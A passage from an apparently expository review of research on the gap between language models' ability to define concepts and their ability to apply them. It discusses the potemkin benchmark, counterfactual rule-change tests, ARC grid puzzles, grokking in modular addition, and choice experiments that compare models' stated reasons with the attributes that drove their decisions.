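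The overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects results on payoff tables, because 630 of the 791 edits came from game theory.

### Whether people would do better

The most serious objection in the LessWrong post is that nobody gave the tasks to people. The potemkin argument depends on a contrast with people, but the post's writer points out that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, as many of Mazur's physics students did. Without a human comparison, we can only guess how often people would fail. The writer guesses that they would fail less often than the models, and still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

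Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether the tasks might be too hard for people. In response, they gave examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would not make. Because they picked the examples to make this point, the examples show that some failures are unlike human ones, but not how many.

The Reddit posts have the advantage that nobody wrote them to illustrate a bias, so they are much less like textbook examples than most test questions. But their right answers are hard to decide, so they need a human comparison most. In one post, a 19-year-old man says that his girlfriend hides her phone from him and that he worries she may not like him. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people are more selfish than oneself. Reasonable experts could disagree about this, and a model whose answer matches the outvoted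 psychologist's gets no credit.

Suppose, for illustration, that each post has a right answer and that each psychologist independently finds it 80% of the time. The majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. A fourth, equally good psychologist would disagree with that majority on 26% of the posts and get a potemkin rate of 0.52. The models actually disagreed with the majority 35% of the time, so most of their apparent failures on these posts could be the kind of disagreement experts have with each other. The paper would be much more convincing if it reported how often the three psychologists agreed.

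This objection has less force for literature and game theory. Whether a poem has the right number of syllables is a matter of fact, and so is whether one strategy always gives a higher payoff than another. Models that had defined the concepts correctly still got about a quarter of the classifications in these two fields wrong. Those answers would be wrong even if people made as many mistakes, though a comparison with people would show whether the error rate is unusual.

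### Adding application tasks to the keystone

Because few teachers would rely on a definition alone, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify *k* examples correctly. They counted a model as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The average score rose from 0.19 when the test required only a definition to 0.40 when it also required four classifications. The simulation left out models that did no better than chance.

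Doubling the score with four questions is a considerable improvement, although the researchers call it modest. Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that was right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time, and one that was right 95% of the time would meet it 60% of the time. The result supports using application tasks to choose between models, but it also shows that four tasks are too few if the model has to apply the concept reliably.

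### Models that disagree with their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it might treat the concept differently each time. To test for this inconsistency, Mancoridis and colleagues had models judge their own examples. They asked each model for five true and five false examples of every concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model each example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. They counted the example and answer as incoherent if the answer did not match what the model had been asked to write.

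They added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, for a total of nine models and 2,880 examples. The overall incoherence score was 0.22. They doubled these scores too, so models disagreed with their own examples about 11% of the time.

Two models account for much of this. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while none of the other seven scored above 0.19. The lowest scores were 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. In game theory, Claude scored 1.04, disagreeing with its own examples 52% of the time, about as often as it would by chance.

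Unlike the main benchmark, this test needs no outside experts, so it avoids the argument over the Reddit posts. But a low score does not show that a model has learned the concept, since someone who wrote and accepted only haiku with the wrong number of syllables would also get a low score. A high score does not show which step went wrong, because the model may have written a bad example and then judged it correctly.

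The researchers conclude that models' failures reflect conflicting ideas of the same concept. This explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 much better than it fits DeepSeek-R1, which disagreed with only 2% of its own examples but failed 52% of its edits. Most of R1's failures must have another cause, such as a consistent misunderstanding, difficulty with the calculations or disagreement with the people marking the answers.

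### The automatic procedure, and whether 0.62 is a lower bound

The same idea works as a test for almost any subject. Mancoridis and colleagues started with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, they had it write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and then mark its own answers in a separate conversation. A model might mark everything correct, so they also had it put a subtle error into each answer and mark the altered version. Overall, the marking went against expectation 31% of the time. Doubled as before, this gives a potemkin rate of 0.62.

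The paper describes this rate as a lower bound, because every disagreement involves at least one mistake. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or the model was wrong to reject it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

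The argument shows that 31% is a lower bound, but not that 0.62 is. If a model answered every question correctly but marked 31% of the answers wrongly, exactly 31% of its cases would contain a mistake, yet the procedure would give a rate of "at least" 0.62. The doubled figure is a lower bound only on twice the share of cases with a mistake. It is still useful for comparison with guessing. Gemini 2.0's rate of 0.86 corresponds to 43% disagreement, not much better than the 50% expected from random marking.

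The 31% is a lower bound on how often at least one of several steps goes wrong, so the share of questions the model answered wrongly could be smaller. If mistakes were split equally between answering and marking, and never coincided, that share would be only about 16%. Some mistakes may also have had nothing to do with the concept. The model may have written an ambiguous question or made a calculation error. It may also have rejected some answers over details, because the instructions told it to accept an answer only if all the reasoning was completely correct.

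The automatic procedure and the incoherence test also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were by far the most incoherent but had below-average rates on the automatic procedure, at 0.46 and 0.36. Gemini 2.0 had one of the lower incoherence scores and the highest rate on the automatic procedure. The LessWrong post notes a similar mismatch: reasoning models were more coherent than others but did no better on the automatic procedure. The two tests use different subject matter, and a stronger model may write itself harder questions. Still, if both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts in general, they should rank the models in a broadly similar order.

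### A proposed explanation: separate pathways for explaining and doing

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) starts with an example of a model breaking a rule it could explain. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and calculated the difference as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it gave the correct method and applied it correctly to the same two numbers. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", by analogy with patients in whom different parts of the brain cannot coordinate.

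The first of the explanation's three parts concerns how models represent symbols. A model stores each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embedding in every context where the token appears. In ordinary text, "9.11" is often a date. When Zhang gave a small 2023 model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, the words "9.11 is a", its continuations included "day", "remembrance" and "tragedy". After "9.9 is a", they included "number" and "decimal". The embeddings also did not keep numbers in order. The embedding for "10" was closer to the one for "1" than to the one for "9".

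The second part concerns calculation. To work out 43 × 78, a model first uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from the earlier tokens. Zhang argues that attention can only average this information, so other layers have to produce the answer, 3354. Because those layers cannot multiply exactly, training leads them to store patterns that link familiar problems to their answers, and these patterns fail on unfamiliar problems.

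The third part bears most directly on definitions. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token in both an explanation of multiplication and a worked calculation, but it doesn't require the model to use the explanation when it does the calculation. To look for a separation between explanations and calculations, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation, and a word problem with its answer. In LLaMA2-7B-chat's internal representations, the instructions formed one group, while the equations and word problems lay closer to each other.

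This is weak evidence for separate pathways. The instructions are a different kind of text from the solved problems, so we would expect a model to represent them differently even if it used the same knowledge for both. A better experiment would alter whatever the model uses to explain multiplication and check whether its answers to multiplication problems changed too. If they did not, that would be good evidence that the pathways are separate.

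The claim that models cannot calculate reliably is also too strong. Attention transforms the information it gathers as well as averaging it, and a model only needs to multiply accurately enough to choose the right token. More importantly, the argument is about what a model can do in a single pass. Zhang cites a proof that such models can solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and excludes models with tools or written-out reasoning from the main analysis.

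In a puzzle that Zhang discusses, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often got this wrong, but reasoning models solve it. Zhang thinks written-out reasoning compensates for the limitation without removing it. That may be how the models work, but if the written steps lead a model to apply a concept correctly, then it is using the knowledge in its explanations to produce its answers.

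Another case in Zhang shows that the form of an application task can decide the result. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, which takes 32,767 moves with 15 discs. Models failed when they had to list the moves for large puzzles, but did well when they could write a short program that listed them. Writing the program is also a use of the method, so the failed lists don't show that the models could only describe it. Few people who understood the puzzle would get through 32,767 moves without a mistake.

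### Describing a strategy and carrying it out

If a model's statement of a principle guides its answer, making it state the principle first should improve the answer. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering. Both are small OpenAI models from 2025.

The questions were about Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition. Two sellers choose where to set up and what to charge, and customers weigh the price against the distance. In one version of Singh's questions, the sellers are cafés in a seaside resort one kilometre square. If the inconvenience of walking rises with the square of the distance, the cafés do best far apart, although it seems intuitive that both should move to the middle. The details were unusual enough that the same problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

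Singh asked eight questions in three wordings, with three attempts at each, under five sets of instructions. Another model, GPT-5.2, marked the 720 answers out of ten. Singh also marked 180 of them and gave 176 the same score as GPT-5.2 did.

Three of the questions required the model to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from prices and sales. For these, GPT-5.2 also graded whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. Each model gave 27 answers under the ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of them and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 10 and applied it correctly in 5.

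In these results, models usually failed to identify the right principle, whereas on the potemkin benchmark they nearly always gave the right definition and then often failed to use it. Choosing which principle applies to a case is part of using it, so a low score for identifying the principle does not show that the models lacked the textbook knowledge. Both scores here also come from the same answer, while the potemkin benchmark asked for the definition separately.

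One set of instructions made the models state the relevant principles, make predictions from them, and only then decide. GPT-5-mini's average score over the eight questions rose by 0.31 points out of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell by 0.40. The changes are small, but GPT-4.1-mini did worse on all eight questions, so for that model, at least, writing the principle down first did not help it apply the principle.

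With these instructions, GPT-5-mini identified the right principle in 7 answers and carried it out in 7, so Singh concludes that the instructions fully closed the gap. But the same table still shows a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers, in which the model most likely identified the principle but failed to carry it out. If so, it did both in only 3 answers, and the totals matched because it reached the right result in another 4 without identifying the right principle. GPT-5-mini also identified the principle less often than before, which narrowed the difference without improving its answers.

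The model could also do the right analysis and then give an answer that contradicted it. One question gave sales figures for two cafés and asked whether the inconvenience of walking rose in proportion to distance or to its square. A $1 discount won an extra 23% of the market when the cafés were half a kilometre apart, but only 11% when they were a kilometre apart, which points to the square. GPT-5-mini tended to make the right comparison but draw the wrong conclusion, and averaged 4.22 out of ten, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 8.61. Reasoning before answering gives a model more chances both to apply a concept and to depart from it.

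### Whether the gap has narrowed in newer models

All seven models in the main potemkin benchmark are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026, so the figures of 27%, 40% and 40% are not estimates for current models. The benchmark's evidence about reasoning models was also mixed. DeepSeek-R1 got 9% of the game theory classifications wrong, against an average of 21%, but tied with Qwen2-VL for the most failures in editing.

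*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) comes closest to this kind of test for 2026 models. It covers the decision procedures of well-known investors, such as Warren Buffett's checklist for buying a company. The first step is to ask whether he understands the business. Buffett has said that he does not understand pharmaceuticals, so a model applying his method to a drug company should reject it at once. A model that describes the checklist but then goes on to discuss the drug company's share price has not followed the method.

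When asked to reconstruct such procedures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 on an overall measure that, according to Chen and Qu, rewards fluent prose. When they checked the individual steps, the best models scored about 0.77. On questions that applied a procedure to a new situation, step scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.62. So even in 2026, a good description could hide mistakes in the procedure.

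These scores cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since 2024, because the tasks and the marking are different. Chen and Qu also call their comparison of models preliminary. Different models marked different answers, and no human experts took the test. Reconstructing an investor's checklist is partly a test of memory, so a missing step may mean that the model never learned that step. In an earlier pilot, scores were 16 percentage points lower on questions about procedures than on factual questions, but this difference disappeared from the overall scores in the larger test.

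Rerunning the potemkin benchmark would be a better way to find out, and most of the work would be easy, because Mancoridis and colleagues have published their data and a program can mark all the game theory answers. But newer models may have seen the published examples in training, so a fair rerun would need new ones. It should also test some people this time.

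## Tests on cases that the training text could not have supplied

Someone who understands carrying in addition can add numbers she has never seen and, with a little care, can add in a number system that has nine digits instead of ten. Someone who has only memorised a table of sums can do neither. Similarly, if a model has abstracted a rule, the rule should keep working when the details change.

Researchers can change the surface of a task (such as the symbols that stand for colours in a puzzle), give a word a new meaning, or change the rule itself. The best changes make the familiar answer wrong, as in the case of the half-built factory that was worth finishing.

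Researchers outside the companies that train large models usually cannot check what the training text contains. They can choose rare cases or write new ones, but they can seldom be certain that the training text contained nothing similar.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well. They describe a task as a function *f*ᵥᵥ(*x*), where *x* is the question and *w* is the set of conditions people normally take for granted. Most tests change *x*, but Wu and colleagues changed *w* and kept the method of solving the task the same.

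In ordinary arithmetic, for example, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the answer is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. Carrying works as usual but starts at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a programming language identical to Python except that it numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a guitar with retuned strings.

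A model might fail such a task only because it missed the new condition, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to test whether it had. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that answers "20" for 18 has understood the condition.

The four models, including GPT-4, consistently did worse on the altered tasks, although they usually did better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the easier check, so it could interpret the new conditions but could not work reliably under them.

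The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Exposure during training explains this much better than difficulty does, since adding in base 9 is no harder than adding in base 8. But memory doesn't explain all of the results, because models that did better on an original task usually did better on its altered version too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

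Some of the failures may have had causes other than a missing concept. A musician asked for a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may recall the tune in its usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. In a drawing task, the share of GPT-3.5's programs that were valid code fell from 99% to 62% when the object had to be upside down. Invalid code is weak evidence about whether a model knows what "upside down" means. Wu and colleagues expected people to cope with the altered tasks given enough time, but did not test this.

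These were models from early 2023, and newer ones have done much better on a related test. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 questions, written by people for an earlier study, that give something familiar a new meaning. One might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition, the two GPT models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time. Recall alone could not produce this switch between meanings. The questions are easier than adding in base 9, though, so they don't show how well the same models would do on all of the 2023 tasks.

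### Words that mean something different here

Most redefinitions in real life are less obvious. In one contract that Wu and Xiao describe, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit at the back. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Anyone who read only the second clause would probably think that the distributor must report the use of a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, but the contract does not require this.

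Wu and Xiao's main experiment used made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were ordinary words with new meanings, invented words, or ordinary words with their usual meanings. Each question had four options and tested a consequence of a term's meaning. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when the models did not see the definitions.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
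|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The models made more errors on familiar words with new meanings than on invented words they had never seen. An invented word has no usual meaning to mislead the model.

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% of the questions correctly without a definition and 97% with the definition from the source. Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own explanation of each term, without seeing the source, and then answer with that explanation in the prompt. This raised its score only to 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong.

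The model had no way of knowing the local meaning, so even a good definition of the ordinary word would have been wrong here. A person in the same position would also have misread many of the terms. These errors therefore don't show that the model's own definitions are useless. The 97% is more informative because it shows that DeepSeek V4 Flash could work out what the new definitions implied. A model that could only recite definitions would gain little from reading a new one.

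Many of the errors were also stable. The model got 229 questions wrong at first, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer ten more times. A model can therefore apply the wrong concept consistently.

Definitions helped less with real contracts. They raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 answers but making 83 correct ones wrong. Some of the remaining errors may have come from flaws in the test. One definition referred to a redacted exhibit, and models had drafted the questions and the answer key. When one of the researchers checked 27 questions from across the study, 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. Two other models had disagreed about most of the 27, so the overall share of bad questions is probably lower.

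### Learning a new word from examples

A model can also learn a word without being given a definition. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) taught models the invented word "bnik" from 20 labelled examples. Alice does not have bnik of the apples if she has 3 of 10, but she does if she has 10 of 15. If she has 10 of 20, she has bnik of them if the word means "at least half" but not if it means "more than half", so the examples have to rule out one of these meanings.

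The researchers gave "bnik" many different meanings and measured the complexity of each by counting the operations in its shortest description. "Less than 5" needs one operation. "Between 5 and 10" needs three, because it joins two comparisons with "and". The largest model, Qwen2-72B, averaged 90% on new cases for the simplest meanings and 74% for those with five operations. Guessing would give 50%. Earlier research found that people also learn simple rules more easily, but nobody tested people on these problems.

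This is good evidence that models can pick up a rule from examples, since no training text explains what "bnik" means in a given prompt, but weaker evidence that they found exactly the right rule. A model that applied the rule "more than 60%" when "bnik" meant "more than half" would still be right about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out meanings that differed from simpler ones in only a few cases. A stricter test would mainly use cases where the plausible rules give different answers, such as 11 apples out of 20. It could also require a definition of "bnik", which the model could not have recalled from training.

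### Grid puzzles, and solving them by the intended rule

The best-known tests of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a simpler set, with ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and three test grids for each puzzle.

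In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. OpenAI's o3, with a medium amount of reasoning and the ability to run code, got 75.6% of the grids right when it received them as rows of digits, each digit standing for a colour. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73%.

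The models' rules gave a different impression. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude Sonnet 4 found the digits that appeared least often and picked the second smallest. It got the right answer, even though the digits were assigned to colours arbitrarily.

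About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than about 20 points. People might also have used some of the same shortcuts as o3 if they had seen digits instead of pictures.

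The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, as in the earlier example of Claude explaining its addition. Beger and colleagues found that a model's grid followed from its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. But when they ran each model three times on a sample of puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so it is hard to say that a model has a particular interpretation of a particular puzzle.

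When given the grids as pictures, the models were better at stating the rule than at following it. O3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but the correct output for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The gap resembles the one on the potemkin benchmark, but the models could not have recited these rules from a textbook. Part of the problem was simply that the models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture.

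Beger and colleagues also replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which should not matter to anyone who has found the rule. GPT-5.2's scores on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% to about 15%. Beger and colleagues think training had made the model too dependent on digits. Alternatively, the model may just be worse at reading rows of punctuation. In either case, it still solved most of the original puzzles with symbols, so digits were not essential to its success.

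### Getting every case right

A puzzle with one test grid gives only one chance to detect that a model's rule is wrong. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tested, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

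If the model had the same 63% chance on every grid, whatever the puzzle, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. It did so on 23% of puzzles, which suggests that it had found a reliable rule for some of them. It could also have found the rule for many others but made a mistake while writing out a grid, since requiring ten correct answers in a row is as strict here as it was in the potemkin simulation. Mondorf and colleagues checked that the examples were enough to identify each rule, but they don't report how often people solve all ten grids.

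They also trained a much smaller network, called VARC, on the puzzles alone. It got all ten test grids right for only 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples of each, and for 58% when trained on 24. Partial rules and shortcuts that fit three examples are less likely to fit 24, so whether a network finds a rule that works on new cases can depend on the amount of data.

### What the latest scores show

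Models have improved quickly on the ARC tests. The program that won the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the objects are, what each action does and how to win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with another set-up. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under the standard conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with the other set-up.

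Under the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves, while under the other it also keeps its earlier reasoning. This had also made a large difference to an older model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 could therefore learn the rules of a new game, even though its July score might have suggested otherwise.

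The high scores are strong evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and a player who misunderstood the rules would usually waste moves. The scores don't show whether the models used the ideas the designers had in mind. Finding that out would take the kind of check that Beger and colleagues made on the earlier puzzles.

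### Modular addition, where a network moves from a table to a rule

It is hard to know which cases are new to a language model. Modular addition, a much simpler task, avoids this problem. Numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Grokking* (2022), Power and colleagues trained small networks on some of the sums in modular addition tables and held out the rest. The networks soon got every training sum right but did badly on the held-out ones, as we would expect if they had memorised the answers. After much more training on the same sums, they solved the held-out ones as well.

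In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the network on 30% of them, so they knew exactly which sums were new and could test every one. A network that gets every sum right can't be following a different rule, such as Kripke's "quus", because that rule would have to differ from addition on at least one of them.

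The network turned each number into an angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and going all the way round the circle brings you back to the start, just as it does on a clock. For the numbers *a* and *b*, the network combined sines and cosines in the way given by a school formula:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The network then scored each possible answer *c* by

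cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network, which had been given no trigonometry, therefore added the scores from several circles with different values of *k*, and only the right answer scored high on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network depended on this method. When they removed the parts of its activity that corresponded to those circles, it could no longer add, but removing the other parts did not make it worse at adding.

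The method had begun to form well before the network's answers to held-out sums improved. For a while, the network contained both the method and the memorised answers, and the memorised answers still interfered with its output. Anyone testing it only on held-out sums at that stage would have concluded that it had learned no general method. So examining a network's internals can reveal a rule that its behaviour does not yet show.

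Modular addition has one exact rule, and the network performed no other task. Large language models are messier. Llama-3, for example, uses arithmetic shortcuts that work only within limited ranges. For a concept such as the sunk cost fallacy, nobody can list every case or specify the right internal method in advance.

### Finding information inside a network and showing that the network uses it

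Researchers often study larger models by training a small program, called a probe, to read some property from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that property, but the network may not have computed it. For example, a sufficiently powerful probe could do the addition itself if it were given only the unprocessed numbers *a* and *b*.

Information that is easy to read from a model's activity may have no effect on what the model does. A model deciding whether to refund a customer may register that the complaint uses British spelling without this affecting its decision. Similarly, a probe might use a model's activity to distinguish stories with sunk costs from stories without them, while the model's own investment decisions depend on something else.

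Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the examples for one puzzle with its activity for two others. One required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, and the other required a different one. At the best layer of the network, the activity was closer to that for the puzzle with the same operation 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the comparison was based on the 16 concepts instead, the activity was closer to that for the puzzle with the same concept only 64.5% of the time.

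Puzzles with the same operation might also have looked alike, so Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that were similar in features such as grid size and colours. The figure fell only to 71.6%, while the visual features alone gave about 60%. So the model seems to group puzzles by what the solver has to do. But it solved all ten grids in fewer than a quarter of the puzzles, and Mondorf and colleagues say they have not shown that it relies on this grouping to produce its answers.

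They suggest changing the activity directly. If researchers shifted the activity for a recolouring puzzle towards the group for removing objects, and the model then started to remove objects, this would show that the grouping affects its answers. Training a model further can also reveal what it relies on, which is the idea behind the inductive bias probe.

Researchers could look for activity in the model that distinguishes stories involving sunk costs from other stories, then suppress it while the model decides whether to continue a failing project. If the model became more likely to continue because of money already spent, but still compared future costs and benefits correctly in problems with no past spending, that would be good evidence that the concept guides its decisions. Suppressing the activity is a better test than raising it far above its normal level, because a large enough increase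 can cause behaviour that the model's ordinary activity never would.

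## Choice experiments that recover the rule behind a model's decisions

Researchers can also study what guides a language model's decisions without looking inside it. They have it make many choices, fit a simple statistical model called a *behavioural model* to those choices, and use it to predict new ones. If its predictions are good, the behavioural model describes an underlying pattern in the language model's decisions, which researchers can compare with the reasons the language model gives.

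### Turning choices into weights

Freedman and Toni had language models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each set to low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence (how reliably patients take the drug), safety and durability, and the aim was the best patient outcome over five years. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

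Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Freedman and Toni therefore showed each problem in four versions, using two orders for the attributes and swapping options A and B within each order. They asked for three answers to each version of 400 problems, which gave 4,800 choices per model in each field. They kept another 100 problems for testing.

They coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. The difference *d* for an attribute is A's level minus B's level, so it runs from −2 to 2. They then fitted a logistic regression:

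logit(*p*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *b*₄*d*₄

*p* is the probability of choosing A, and logit(*p*) is its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weights *b*₁ to *b*₄ measure how much each attribute affects the choice, and *b*₀ measures any general preference for the option labelled A. Fitting the formula means finding the values of *b*₀ to *b*₄ that make the observed choices most probable.

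Here is an invented example, with *b*₀ set to zero.

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.6 | high | low | +2 | +1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | low | high | −2 | −1.0 |
| Safety | 1.5 | low | medium | −1 | −1.5 |
| Durability | 0.3 | medium | low | +1 | +0.3 |

The contributions add up to −1.0, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27, and the formula predicts B. The *driver* is the attribute that favours the predicted option most, which here is safety. Suppose the language model picks B and says adherence mattered most. The formula predicted its choice, but the model gave the wrong reason. This would be an easy mistake to make, because the drugs differ by two levels on adherence and only one on safety.

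### Whether models name the attribute that drove the choice

Freedman and Toni tested four small models from 2025, each with and without reasoning. The fitted formulas predicted 80.4% of the choices on held-out problems. A formula that gave every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2%, and a rule that picked the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%, so the models weighed some attributes more heavily than others.

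The 80.4% is close to the best a formula of this kind could do, because the models were not fully consistent. Freedman and Toni compared pairs of answers to the same problem, across its four versions and three samples, and found that they agreed only 73% of the time. If a model makes its more common choice with probability *q*, two of its answers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 0.73 when *q* is about 0.84. A rule that ignored the order of the options could therefore be right at most about 84% of the time.

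The models also had to name the most important attribute for each choice, and the attribute they named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. In a separate conversation, Freedman and Toni had each model score how decisive every attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver about as often (61.3%).

The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% makes the models look worse at giving reasons than they were. The driver always favours the option that the formula predicts, so in the 19.6% of cases where the prediction was wrong, a reason for the model's actual choice would count as a mismatch. If all the matches came from the cases that the formula predicted correctly, the models named the driver in about 76% of those cases.

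But a model could do fairly well by naming any attribute on which its chosen option was better. If all the levels were equally likely, 24% of the problems would have only one attribute in favour of each option, so the one favouring the chosen option would have to be the driver. Picking at random among the attributes that favoured the chosen option would then match the driver about 60% of the time, or slightly more. So 76% suggests that the models had some knowledge of their reasons, but much of their success could have come from giving any plausible reason.

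Some of the mismatches were close calls. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model actually chose, the named attribute differed from it in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Naming the second most important of two nearly equal attributes is a minor error, but 11.0% is too high to dismiss when the contributions are this far apart.

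Reasoning before answering helped three of the four models name the driver in all three fields. GPT-5-nano's agreement on policies, for example, rose from 55% to 75%. Ministral 3 did worse with reasoning in every field, although its reasoning version was a separately trained model and its choices were also harder to predict.

As a control, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the drug's packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and it was the driver in at most 1.6%. The models were therefore responding to the meaning of the attributes. The main results also held for two models choosing between hospital cybersecurity plans described by six attributes. The formulas predicted 85% and 89% of their choices, while the models named the driver in 64% and 56% of cases.

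### Removing the attribute

When a model's stated reason differs from the attribute that the formula identifies as driving its choices, the formula could be wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this by either removing an attribute from both options or setting it to medium for both, then asking again.

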